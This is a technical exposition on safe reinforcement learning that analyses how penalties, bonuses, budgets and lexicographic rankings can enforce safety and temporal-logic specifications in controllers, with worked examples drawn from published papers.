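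At equal mean return, agents trained with a weighted sum averaged 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, while agents trained with a budget of one violation per episode averaged 1.04. If their returns are equal, a weighted sum gives the same score to an agent that commits one violation in every episode and to one that commits ten in every tenth episode and none in the rest. The budgeted objective stops crediting an episode's return once the agent exceeds the budget, so good episodes can't make up for a bad one. The budgeted agents could also observe their running totals, but giving the same information to agents trained with a weighted sum did not produce the same control over bad episodes, so the difference came from the objective.

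### Why no best policy exists

In the two-state example, no policy has the highest QoC return among those that satisfy □◇b, so the designer cannot drop the weights and ask for that policy directly. If a policy satisfies the formula with certainty and γ = 0.99, its return G is below 100 because every run visits s₁ at some point. Staying in s₀ for one extra step before following the same policy gives a return of 1 + 0.99G, which is higher than G because G is below 100. The delay does not affect whether the formula holds, so the new policy satisfies it too.

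Every policy that satisfies the specification can therefore be improved by waiting. Bozkurt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by mixing policies. If the controller in s₀ chooses at random between following a satisfying policy and staying, it visits s₁ less often and gets a higher return, but it still visits s₁ infinitely often. As the probability of staying approaches 1, the return approaches 100, which only a policy that never visits s₁ can reach.

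*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when the controller has to reach a goal only once. (ω-regular specifications include everything LTL can express.) In the paper's example, the controller earns a reward of 1 every second step until it moves to a goal state, where it earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, leaving after about 200 steps gives a return of 43.1, leaving after about 400 gives 48.9, and the return approaches 49.7 as the controller waits longer. A deterministic, memoryless policy that reaches the goal has to leave at once, so its return is 0.

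Pure safety specifications are an exception. If some policy is certain to stay safe, then there is an optimal safe policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and a suitable penalty can enforce it. A requirement such as "never touch the wall" applies at every step, so the controller gains nothing by postponing it.

Discounting the two rewards separately removes the all-or-nothing effect in the two-state example, but there is still no best policy. Shah and colleagues discount their specification reward only at accepting visits, so longer gaps between visits don't reduce it. A memoryless policy that moves to s₁ with any positive probability therefore earns the full specification reward. The learner does better by making this probability ever smaller, as long as it doesn't reach zero. In practice, the learner may stop satisfying the specification altogether. At a probability of 0.0001 per step,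 about 90% of 1,000-step training episodes contain no visit, so the learner gets little evidence that visits are rewarded.

### Policies that come close

Because there may be no best policy, Bozkurt and colleagues look for a near-optimal one. Let v be the least upper bound on the QoC returns of policies that satisfy the specifications with the highest possible probability. A policy in this group is near-optimal if its return is at least v − ν, where ν is a margin the designer chooses.

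A random policy can do this. If the controller in s₀ moves to s₁ with probability p at each step, its QoC return is

1/[(1 − γ)(1 + γp)]

With γ = 0.99, this is 91.0 for p = 0.1, 99.0 for p = 0.01 and 99.9 for p = 0.001. All three policies visit s₁ infinitely often with probability 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this works in any finite MDP. They first remove every action that would lower the best achievable probability of satisfying the specifications. At each step, the controller picks one of the remaining actions at random with a small probability, and otherwise picks the one best for performance. The random choices ensure that it keeps returning to accepting states wherever possible, and the performance lost to them goes to zero as they become rarer. In a test on a 30-cell grid, only one cell gave a reward, and the robot had to keep visiting another cell two steps away. With 5%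 random choices, the learned policy had a return of about 85 once it reached the rewarded cell, compared with a maximum of about 88.

A robot that relies on random choices to carry out a task can take extremely long. Suppose it must visit a cell four steps from the rewarded one, and the performance policy steers it straight back after every random step. If it picks one of four directions at random 5% of the time, each step has a 1/80 chance of being a random step in the right direction. The robot needs about four of these in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 41 million. The robot still satisfies the recurrence formula with probability 1.

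A finite-memory policy can instead count steps and make each visit after a fixed number of them. In the two-state example, a controller that visits s₁ every 70 steps has a return of 99.0, about the same as the random policy with p = 0.01, but its visits are evenly spaced.

Zeitler and colleagues use a different finite-memory policy for their general result, which requires that some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. They remove all states from which this is no longer possible. The controller then follows the best performance policy for k steps and switches permanently to a policy that carries out the specification. If rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and r_max, the switch costs at most

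r_max γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ)

The designer increases k until this is below the chosen margin. (The paper's proof has this inequality reversed.) If the model is known, an algorithm can find both policies in polynomial time or report that no policy is certain to satisfy the specification.

This result concerns only the final policy, and the learner may violate the specification during training. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* presents a method that also switches between policies but is designed to maintain a desired level of satisfaction throughout learning.

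### How long the controller may wait

A near-optimal policy may postpone the whole task. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, and everything from step 459 onwards adds less than 1 to it. If the designer accepts a loss of 1, the controller can ignore the specification until then. This permitted delay grows quickly with γ:

| γ | Steps until the future is worth less than 1% of the maximum | Time at 100 steps per second |
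|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.44 seconds |
| 0.99 | 459 | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 46 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 7.7 minutes |

A designer who raises γ to keep the loop stable therefore also lets the controller postpone its task for longer. A smaller margin ν has the same effect. At γ = 0.99, reducing the accepted loss from 1 to 0.1 extends the permitted delay from 459 to 688 steps, so a policy closer to the optimum may start the task later.

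In the two-state example, the return does not show whether a policy postpones its visits to s₁. One controller could stay in s₀ for 458 steps and then alternate between the two states forever. Another could move to s₁ with a probability of about 0.5% at each step in s₀, so that it visits s₁ about every 200 steps from the start. Both have a QoC return of 99.5 and satisfy □◇b with probability 1. Zeitler and colleagues use this kind of equivalence to prove that a random, memoryless policy can also be near-optimal.

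In the long run, the first controller earns only 0.5 per step and the second about 0.995. The discounted return barely reflects this difference because almost all of it comes after step 458. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the long-run average is a better measure of performance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* ranks a temporal specification above an average reward and looks for near-optimal policies. The average reflects the first controller's poor later performance, but no finite delay affects it, so a controller could still wait a million steps before its first visit.

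### Learning when to switch

Zeitler and colleagues also show how to turn the task into an ordinary reward problem that a learner can solve without a model. They add a step counter to the state. After a certain number of steps, every visit to an accepting state has a small chance of moving the run to a success level. A run that has not reached this level by a later step m receives a large penalty. The policy may depend on the counter only for the first k steps, and after that it must treat a given state the same way every time. Without this rule, a controller could carry out the task until step m and then abandon it.

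They prove that suitable values for the chance, the penalty and m always exist. These values depend on the smallest probabilities of certain paths through the MDP, which a model-free learner does not know.

In their aircraft experiments, a simulated follower tracks a leader by switching between an experimental controller and a safe one. The follower earns a reward of 1 for each step it uses the experimental controller. The specification requires it to keep a safe distance and reach a target region, in one case after passing two obstacles. In the fleet scenario, two followers must keep returning to the same region without getting too close to each other. The penalty for a safety violation or an unfinished task is r_max/[(1 − γ)γᵀ], where T is the maximum episode length. With γ = 0.995 and T = 400, this is about 1,485. A penalty at step T, discounted back to the start, equals 200, the highest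 possible return.

The main comparison is between two versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. Both penalise safety violations, but only one also penalises an unfinished task. "Reward" is the share of steps flown with the experimental controller, and "success" is the share of episodes that met the whole specification.

| Scenario | Reward, no task penalty | Success | Reward, with task penalty | Success |
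|---|---|---|---|---|
| One follower | 78.4% | 2% | 53.1% | 100% |
| One follower, two obstacles | 94.3% | 20% | 89.2% | 100% |
| Two followers | 99.2% | 0% | 59.4% | 100% |

Carrying out the task reduced reward by 5 to 40 percentage points. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that treats the specification as a constraint, succeeded in 100%, 0% and 12% of episodes, but it was trained for only about a quarter as many steps. A third algorithm, soft actor-critic, succeeded in the first two scenarios. For the fleet, the paper's table lists 100% success, but according to the text, this algorithm never sent the aircraft to the target.

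These success rates cover only finite episodes. The controllers also observed the elapsed time throughout, so the rule that makes a finite test informative about an endless run did not apply. In the fleet scenario, the episode may end in success each time both followers have visited the region, which encourages visits as often as possible. The results show that the penalty makes a learner finish a task on time, but they are weaker evidence about recurrence.

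In the satellite experiment, the controller had to move to a target orbit with little thrust. The best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum, but only 37% more when another satellite was in the way. An obstacle should not reduce the energy a transfer needs, and Zeitler and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between training runs. They also suspect that the task penalty was so much larger than the thrust reward that saving energy had little effect on what the policy learned.

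### Deadlines

The penalty at step T acts as a deadline, and a designer can also write a deadline into the specification by replacing □◇b with □◇[0,99]b, which requires at every step that a visit occur within the next 99 steps. A run of 100 steps without a visit proves a violation, so this is a safety specification. An optimal policy exists once the state includes the number of steps since the last visit. In the two-state example, this policy visits s₁ exactly every 100 steps and has a return of 99.42. Requiring a visit every 10 steps would reduce the return to 90.45.

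Randomness makes deadlines harder to use. If every policy has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of missing each deadline, it is certain to miss one over an infinite run, just as the patrol robot is certain to scrape eventually in the narrow hall. A task that the controller could complete with probability 1 without a deadline then has a satisfaction probability of 0 under every policy, so this probability can't be used to tell good policies from bad ones. The designer has to limit the length of the mission or specify an acceptable rate of missed deadlines.

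The counter also enlarges the learning problem. A deadline of 100 steps can multiply the number of states by 100, which would take the baby-monitoring robot from 940 product states to 94,000.

With the same counter, a bonus can make the controller visit s₁ infrequently but forever. Suppose a visit to s₁ earns a bonus of 2 only if the controller has spent at least 49 steps in s₀ since its last visit, or since the start. An early visit then loses 1, a visit after 49 steps gains 1, and waiting longer only discounts the gain. The optimal policy visits s₁ every 50 steps, with a QoC return of 98.5. Any bonus above 1 gives the same schedule in this example, so the designer sets the visit frequency through the waiting time instead of by tuning a weight.

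## Sizing penalties and bonuses so that one reward is enough

A single reward can be enough when a finite part of a run determines whether the specification is met. For safety, the designer subtracts a penalty for failure from the QoC reward. If the penalty is large enough, every policy that maximises the total is safe and has the highest QoC return of all safe policies. For a region that the controller must reach by a deadline, the designer adds a bonus for being inside and a penalty for leaving. In both cases, formulas give the required size of these terms.

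### The viability kernel

Suppose the patrol robot is driving towards the wall at 5 cells per step and can slow down by 1 cell per step. If it brakes as hard as it can, it covers another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops. It can therefore stop in time if the wall is 11 cells ahead, but if the wall is 10 cells ahead, a collision is already unavoidable.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For this robot, it contains every state in which the wall is further away than the braking distance. Outside the kernel, the controller can delay failure but not prevent it. With a top speed of 5, the delay is at most 4 steps. A penalty for touching the wall therefore has to influence a decision that the controller makes several steps earlier, and discounting weakens the penalty over those steps.

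### How large the penalty must be

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when a penalty is large enough. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, the reward is bounded and failure ends the run. They also assume that failure comes at most T steps after the first state outside the kernel. Under these conditions there is a finite p* such that, for every penalty above p*, all optimal controllers are safe from every state in the kernel and are also optimal for the constrained task, which is to maximise the QoC return among safe controllers. In discrete time,

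p* = [R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

- R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel. Multiplied by the fraction next to it, it gives the most that the controller can collect between leaving the kernel and failing.
- R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads out of the kernel or that the controller takes outside it. R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that keeps the state inside. Their difference limits what the controller can gain at the moment it leaves, and dividing by γ accounts for this gain coming one step earlier.
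- V_min is the lowest return that the best safe controller gets from any state in the kernel.
- Dividing by γᵀ makes up for the discounting of a penalty that may come T steps late.

The proof compares values inside and outside the kernel. A higher penalty lowers the value of every state outside, because failure is certain there. Above p*, even the most rewarding unsafe action is worth less than the least rewarding safe one. A safe controller never incurs the penalty, so the penalty does not change how safe controllers rank against each other. In theory, the designer can therefore make it arbitrarily large.

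If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and T = 10, the formula allows for an unsafe controller that collects 12 rewards of 1: one for the action that leaves the kernel and 11 outside it. The penalty comes with the last reward, so it is discounted by γ¹¹. At γ = 0.9, the 12 rewards add up to 7.18 after discounting and the penalty is multiplied by 0.314, so any penalty above 7.18/0.314 = 22.9 is enough.

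| γ | Sufficient penalty, rewards from 0 to 1 | Sufficient penalty, rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,095 | 4,096 |
| 0.9 | 22.9 | 31.9 |
| 0.99 | 12.7 | 111.7 |
| 0.999 | 12.1 | 1,011 |

When γ is low, the penalty must be huge because a failure 11 steps away is heavily discounted. In the right-hand column, the penalty also rises as γ approaches 1. That column assumes that the worst safe state loses 1 per step for ever, which gives a discounted total of −100 at γ = 0.99. Failure would end these losses, so the penalty has to outweigh them. The smallest penalty in this case is about 31, near γ = 0.92. Adding 1 to every reward turns the right-hand column into the left-hand one. The same change stopped the robot from tipping over on purpose to end its episode.

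### Rewards that raise or lower the threshold

The formula uses the worst case for every term, so a smaller penalty is often enough. Massiani and colleagues calculated the smallest whole-number penalty for a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used γ = 0.6 and three rewards. With a reward of 1 at the desired equilibrium and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111, because a satellite that is already certain to fail can collect this reward before it fails. When they subtracted reward for high speed and thrust, the penalty had to be at least 136, because some safe states then had very low values.

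Positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold. Rewards that make learning easier, such as the reward for being near the right distance, often raise it.

The size of the penalty needed depends most on the time to failure. In another of their examples, a robot loses reward while it stays on a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. The penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 295 if it lasts five. A designer can reduce this threshold by penalising the earliest sign that failure is inevitable. In the example with rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.5, ending the run with a penalty at the first step outside the kernel cuts the sufficient penalty from 4,095 to 3. The designer has to know where the kernel ends, which is seldom possible for the whole state space but may be easy for a robot that has driven off a shelf.

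Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, charge a penalty C at every step after a violation instead of once. If a violation comes at most H steps after an unsafe action, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards. (Their definition starts counting H one step later, at the first state from which a violation is inevitable, but their proof needs the count to start at the action.) In the example above, H is 11, and at γ = 0.9 the penalty has to exceed 2.19 per step, or 21.9 in total. The one-off penalty of 22.9 is larger by exactly 1 because the formula of Massiani and colleagues allows for a reward in the failure state.

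This version needs only H and the range of rewards. Thomas and colleagues estimate the range from data and update C during training. Their learner simulates a few steps ahead with a learned model of the plant, so it can discover many violations without committing them. On four simulated walking and running robots, its returns were similar to or higher than those of several model-free safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

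### When large penalties cause trouble

Some plants have no bound on the time to failure. One example is the plant that doubles its state at every step, if its input is limited to between −1 and 1 and it fails when the state reaches 2 or −2. The kernel is the range from −1 to 1. Full braking delays failure for 10 steps from 1.001 and for 20 steps from 1.000001. T grows without limit as the starting state gets closer to the kernel, so the formula gives no finite penalty. Massiani and colleagues argue that real machines usually do fail within a bounded time, and that models which predict otherwise are least accurate near the boundary. A plant with finitely many states always meets the assumption of a bounded time to failure.

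The theorem also requires an exact optimum, which a neural network does not find. If the penalty is thousands of times larger than the ordinary rewards, small errors in the network's estimate of the penalty can hide differences in performance. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger C reduced violations but slowed the improvement in reward. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore a sensible choice, even though the theory allows any larger one.

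A smooth penalty that starts at zero and grows with the size of the violation avoids the sudden drop, but it can leave the best position beyond the limit at any finite weight. Suppose a controller receives a reward of x for holding the plant at position x, the limit is 1, and the penalty beyond the limit is w(x − 1)². The best position is 1 + 1/(2w), which is 5% over the limit for w = 10 and 0.5% over for w = 100. *CSPO* (2026) makes the same point about smooth penalties in general and adds that large weights can make the learner's gradient estimates noisier and its behaviour too cautious. Penalising the distance itself instead of its square does not always prevent violations either. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that its distance penalty, studied in continuous time, still permits excursions at any finite weight.

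Many popular learning algorithms, including soft actor-critic, add a bonus for randomness to the return, scaled by a temperature α. The optimal policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/α), so it can still choose an unsafe action however large the penalty. With α = 1 and an unsafe action worth 10 less than the safe one, the policy picks the unsafe action about once in 22,000 choices. If it faces this choice at every step, it has a 36% chance of failing within 10,000 steps.

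*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that a finite penalty still makes the policy's mode safe, but the penalty has to grow with the temperature. The mode always takes the most likely action, and engineers often deploy it after training.

Randomness in training also helps because the learner avoids states in which few actions are safe. In one test, the reward drew a pendulum towards a tilt of 40°, which its motor was too weak to hold, and tilting more than 90° counted as a failure, with a penalty of 90. Controllers trained at higher temperatures leaned less and withstood stronger random disturbances. A hopping robot also became more robust but moved more slowly, and at high temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still.

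### Random dynamics

The penalty has to be larger when failure is possible but not certain. At γ = 0.9, the patrol robot that crosses between its rooms every ten steps gets a QoC return of 8.74 through the narrow hall and 7.19 through the wide one. Each crossing of the narrow hall has a 1% chance of a scrape. If scrapes happen on the second step of a crossing, the expected discounted number of scrapes is about 0.006, so the penalty per scrape has to exceed about 260 before the wide hall scores higher. If the chance were 0.01%, the penalty would have to exceed about 26,000. A learner without the probability of a scrape cannot calculate the penalty in advance.

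Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty for undiscounted tasks that end either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. It has to exceed

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

Here C stands for controllability, not the per-step penalty above. Controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. D is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy that is certain to finish. If the rewards span a range of 1 and D is 20, the penalty must exceed 20 in a deterministic task with C = 1, but 2,000 if C is 0.01.

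The theorem also states that every smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, which cannot be true in general. If the safe goal is as close as the unsafe state and every step gives the same negative reward, any extra penalty is enough.

D and C are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the learner use the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty. They tested this on a grid with lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. With fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the robot went into the lava when the penalty was small and learned more slowly when it was large, while the learned penalty gave a good balance. In a harder simulated navigation task, the learned penalty led to far fewer failures than two algorithms that treat safety as a constraint, but also to lower returns.

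Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random dynamics. Suppose a safe action has a risk of at most p, and an unsafe one leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition on the penalty can hold only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so unsafe actions must be clearly riskier than safe ones. For rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 1.24 per step, compared with 0.11 without randomness. They also say that q can never exceed p, but then no penalty would meet the condition.

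### Why a penalty cannot set a tolerated risk

If every policy carries some risk, the designer may want to limit the risk instead of ruling it out. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which no penalty reliably limits it.

Suppose the controller makes one choice. With probability θ it takes a risky action, which brings a reward of 1 after one step and then failure. Otherwise it stays safe and earns nothing. With γ = 0.1, the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. If the designer limits this risk to 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

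The penalty p comes one step after the reward, so the penalised return is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

The controller always takes the risky action if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of θ gives a return of zero. The policy that always fails then scores the same as the safe policy and the one the designer wants, so a learner could end up with any of them.

This is the same all-or-nothing behaviour as in the two-state recurrence example. The problem disappears when no risk is tolerated, because the controller never has to balance safe actions against unsafe ones. The task inside the kernel is then an ordinary MDP with the unsafe actions removed. If the risk limit is above zero, the designer needs a constrained MDP, which limits the risk directly.

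### Reaching a target

Getting to a target and staying there requires rewards as well as penalties. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* gives a rule for a controller that must reach a target once, within a time limit, without entering a forbidden state. Reaching the target earns a bonus α, and a violation ends the run and incurs a penalty greater than α. The weight on control cost must be less than α/τ, where τ is the highest total cost of a run under some policy that meets all the constraints. The paper's theorem covers deterministic plants without discounting.

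With α = 100 and τ = 50, for example, the penalty has to be above 100 and the cost weight below 2. Any successful run that costs at most 50 then has a total above zero. A run that never arrives has a total of at most zero, and a violation makes the total negative. The cheapest successful run costs at most 50, so it has the highest total. To estimate τ, the designer first has to find a policy that meets the constraints, which the paper does by solving an easier minimum-time problem.

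*Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) handles a stricter requirement, that the state enter a goal region by step m and stay there through step n. The region can be a small band around the target, so the requirement covers both settling time and steady-state error. Unlike rule-of-thumb tuning, the method comes with a guarantee for deterministic plants.

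The designer starts with any base reward that stays between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The method adds a bonus b at every step inside the region and subtracts an exit penalty e whenever the state leaves it. It also sets a threshold σ such that every run with a return above σ meets the requirement. If the same bounds hold inside and outside the region, the conditions simplify to

σ(1 − γ) − L < b ≤ [σ(1 − γ) − U]/γᵐ

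e ≥ U + [(U + b)(1 − (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) − σ]/γⁿ⁻¹

The lower limit on b ensures that a run which is always inside the region passes the test even with the worst base rewards. The upper limit ensures that a run which enters after step m fails even with the best ones. The exit penalty does the same for a run that leaves at step n and comes straight back. A suitable b exists if

σ > U/(1 − γ) + (U − L)γᵐ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)]

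Suppose the base rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ is 0.99, and the robot must settle within 100 steps and stay until step 200. The threshold σ must then be above 57.7. If σ is 100, the bonus must be more than 2 and at most 2.73. A bonus of 2.5 requires an exit penalty of about 1,106.

| Run | Return | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters the region | at most 0 | no |
| Enters at step 101 and stays | at most 91.5 | no |
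| Inside from step 1, leaves at step 200, returns at step 201 | just under 100 at most | no |
| Enters at step 93 and stays | at most 99.2 | no |
| Enters at step 23 and stays | at least 100.4 | yes |

Every run that passes the test meets the requirement, but a run can meet the requirement and still fail the test, as the one that enters at step 93 does. A run always passes if it enters by step 23 and stays, and one that enters between steps 24 and 92 passes only if its base rewards are high enough.

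If some policy passes the test, the optimal policy also passes and so meets the requirement. A designer who can simulate the run could check both time limits directly. The test is more useful when the learner has only a value estimate, but that estimate has to be on the same side of σ as the true value. The test applies only to single runs. If half of a controller's runs return 150 and half enter too late and return 91.5, the average is about 121, well above the threshold, even though half the runs fail the requirement.

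The bonus also changes which successful controller is best. Entering the region one step earlier earns another 2.5, while the base reward varies by at most 1 per step. The learner will therefore hurry into the region even if a slower approach would save energy and still meet the deadline. A failure penalty doesn't change how safe controllers rank, because they never incur it.

### Results on a pendulum and a lander

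De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with γ = 0.99, a settling limit of 500 steps and a requirement to stay until step 1,000.

| | Inverted pendulum | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | tabular Q-learning | Double DQN, a neural-network method |
| Threshold | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Bonus per step | about 15,200 | about 3,040 |
| Exit penalty | about 35 billion | about 6.9 billion |
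| Training sessions that solved the task | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The pendulum's returns fell during training to around minus ten billion, although the learned policies worked. As the learner got better at reaching the region, random exploratory actions more often pushed the pendulum out and triggered the exit penalty. A designer who uses the return test therefore has to run the policy without exploration.

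The lander's average training return rose above the threshold, but the simulator stopped each training episode after a correct landing, so the lander could never leave the region afterward and incur the exit penalty. The results therefore do not show that a neural network can learn with a penalty of billions. De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that such large and rare rewards can make deep learning harder.

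The pendulum's terms were larger than the formulas require. With a threshold of 20 and a bonus of 29, an exit penalty of 66 million would be enough, and the test would still pass every run that enters the region within 100 steps and stays there. That penalty is about 1/500 of the one used, but still very large compared with base rewards between −16 and 0.

Most of the exit penalty's remaining size comes from discounting over the time the controller has to stay. In the example with σ = 100 and a bonus of 2.5, the penalty rises from 1,106 to about 22,600 if the robot has to stay until step 500, and to 3.4 million if it has to stay until step 1,000. With γ raised to 0.999, a threshold of 12,000 and a bonus of 13.1, an exit penalty of only about 3,000 is enough to enforce staying until step 1,000.

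### Recurrence has no such threshold

The exit penalty is finite only because the requirement ends at a fixed step n. As n grows, the penalty grows without limit, so the method can't certify that the robot stays in the region forever. It also can't certify recurrence, such as endless patrolling. Discounting makes the difference in return between a run that patrols forever and one that stops late enough negligible, so if the first passes the test, the second does too.

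The penalty theorem doesn't help here, because a recurrence specification has no step at which to apply the penalty. There may also be no optimal policy for a penalty to recover, as Bozkurt and colleagues showed with a two-state example.

A deadline turns a recurrence requirement into a safety requirement, so the theorem applies again. If the two-state controller must visit s₁ at least every 100 steps and a missed deadline ends the run, the best safe controller has a return of at least 98 from every state in the kernel. The formula for p* then gives a negative number, so losing future rewards is enough to make the controller meet its deadlines without any added penalty.

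## Ranking safety, specification and performance

A designer can rank the objectives in lexicographic order instead of choosing weights and penalties. For the patrol robot, safety comes first, the patrol specification second and the QoC return third. The policy with the higher safety probability is always preferred. The probability of satisfying the specification decides only between equally safe policies, and the return decides only between policies that tie on both probabilities.

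Bozkurt and colleagues developed a model-free algorithm for this ranking. It also covers recurrence specifications, which no finite penalty can enforce.

### Three tables of values

The algorithm works in a product MDP that includes two automata, one for the safety specification ψ and one for the other specification φ. For every action in every product state, it stores three value estimates. After each step, it moves each estimate a little towards a target that depends on the next state s′:

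| Table | Target |
|---|---|
| Safety | r_ψ + (1 − r_ψ) × the best safety value in s′, or 0 if the step violated ψ |
| Specification | r_φ + (1 − r_φ) × the best specification value in s′ if s′ is accepting, otherwise (1 − r_φ²) × that value |
| QoC | the QoC reward + γ × the QoC value of the action that the robot takes in s′ |

The safety and specification tables use the accepting-state reward described earlier, so for small r_ψ and r_φ their values are close to probabilities. Suppose the robot has the following estimates in some state, and the tolerance for both safety and specification is 0.05.

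| Action | Safety | Specification | QoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.99 | 0.64 | 30 |
| Down | 1.00 | 0.62 | 41 |
| Left | 1.00 | 0.20 | 55 |
| Right | 0.80 | 1.00 | 70 |

The robot first keeps the actions whose safety value is within 0.05 of the best, which rules out "right". Of these, it keeps the actions whose specification value is within 0.05 of the best, which rules out "left". It then takes "down", which has the higher QoC value of the two remaining actions. With a small probability υ, it instead picks one of these two at random, so that it keeps returning to accepting states.

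The best specification value in s′ must come from an action that passes the safety test there. Otherwise the action "right" could make a state look promising even though the robot will never take that action.

Q-learning fills the safety and specification tables, and a related algorithm, SARSA, fills the QoC table. Q-learning calculates values as if the robot will act as well as possible from the next state on, so these tables estimate what the robot could achieve, even while it is still experimenting. SARSA uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if it is random. The QoC values must account for random choices because the robot keeps making them after training.

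The difference can change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can settle in cell X, which earns 1 per step, or in cell Y, which earns 0.9. In either cell, a random choice sends it away 2.5% of the time, for 100 steps if it was in X and one step if it was in Y. With γ = 0.99, Q-learning would value the cells at 100 and 90, so its policy would settle in X. The actual returns under these random choices are 38.9 for X and 87.8 for Y, so SARSA's policy settles in Y.

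### A grid with two routes

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 30-cell grid mentioned earlier. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the edge of the grid or an obstacle blocks it, it stays where it is. The safety specification forbids the robot from spending two consecutive steps in one marked cell. The other specification requires it to eventually stay on the right-hand side for good and keep visiting one particular cell.

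One route to the right leads through the marked cell. When the robot tries to leave that cell, it has a 20% chance of slipping against the edge or the obstacle, which keeps it there for a second step. The other route passes between cells that trap the robot permanently. It has a 20% chance of slipping into one on each of two moves, so it gets through with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

| Route | Safety | Specification | Both together |
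|---|---|---|---|
| Through the marked cell | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Between the traps | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A learner given the single formula ψ ∧ φ takes the route through the marked cell, because 0.8 is more than 0.64. The ranked learner takes the route between the traps, which raises the safety probability by 0.2 and lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.36. Adding a safety requirement to the formula therefore does not give safety priority.

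Training took 131,072 episodes of 1,024 steps each, or about 134 million steps. The product MDP has at most 270 states, so this is almost half a million steps per state. The return from the rewarded cell onwards was about 85, close to the maximum of about 88. The maximum is below 100 because slips keep pushing the robot out of that cell. The random choices account for the difference between 85 and 88.

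### How small is small enough

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a near-optimal policy in any MDP with finitely many states. The proof requires "sufficiently small" values for r_ψ, r_φ, both tolerances and υ. How small they must be depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know, as it does when the specification reward is used on its own.

The tolerances are the most delicate of these. For the patrol robot, a safety tolerance of 0.05 is too large. If the robot crosses the narrow hall once and uses the wide hall ever after, it stays safe with probability 0.99. That is only 0.01 below the best safety value, so the tolerance keeps the narrow hall as an option. But the robot faces the same choice at every crossing, so it can take the 1% risk again and again. Its probability of staying safe over an endless run is then zero.

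*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives a general bound on this loss. In its algorithm for ranking ordinary rewards, a tolerance of τ per step can reduce the return on the top objective by up to τ/(1 − γ). The safety table in the grid experiment had r_ψ = 0.0001, which corresponds to γ = 0.9999, and a final tolerance of 0.05. These settings give a bound of 500, which is uninformative for a value that cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 would require a tolerance below 0.000001.

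To guarantee no loss at all, Skalse and colleagues require a tolerance below the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. They acknowledge that a designer generally cannot determine this in advance. (The condition must mean the smallest difference above zero. Actions that tie have a difference of zero, and lower objectives matter only when there are ties.)

A tiny tolerance causes other problems. With r_φ = 0.01, a ten-step detour on the way to an accepting state lowers the specification value by about 0.1% without changing the satisfaction probability. If the tolerance is smaller than that, the robot has to take the fastest route, which leaves little freedom to improve its QoC return. Estimates also fluctuate during learning. At the experiment's final learning rate of 0.05, the safety estimate for a move with a 20% risk has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is larger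 than the tolerance.

One reported result does not match the stated settings. In the cell to the left of the marked one, moving up or down carries a 10% risk of slipping into the marked cell, and then a 20% risk of staying there too long. The safety loss is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is below a tolerance of 0.05, so with exact values the robot would keep both moves. Bozkurt and colleagues report that it eliminated them and do not explain why.

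*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) partly solves the problem of unknown parameters. It shows that a learner can find optimal policies for these objectives in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. The designer does not have to choose one small parameter value in advance, but still cannot tell when the current policy has become optimal.

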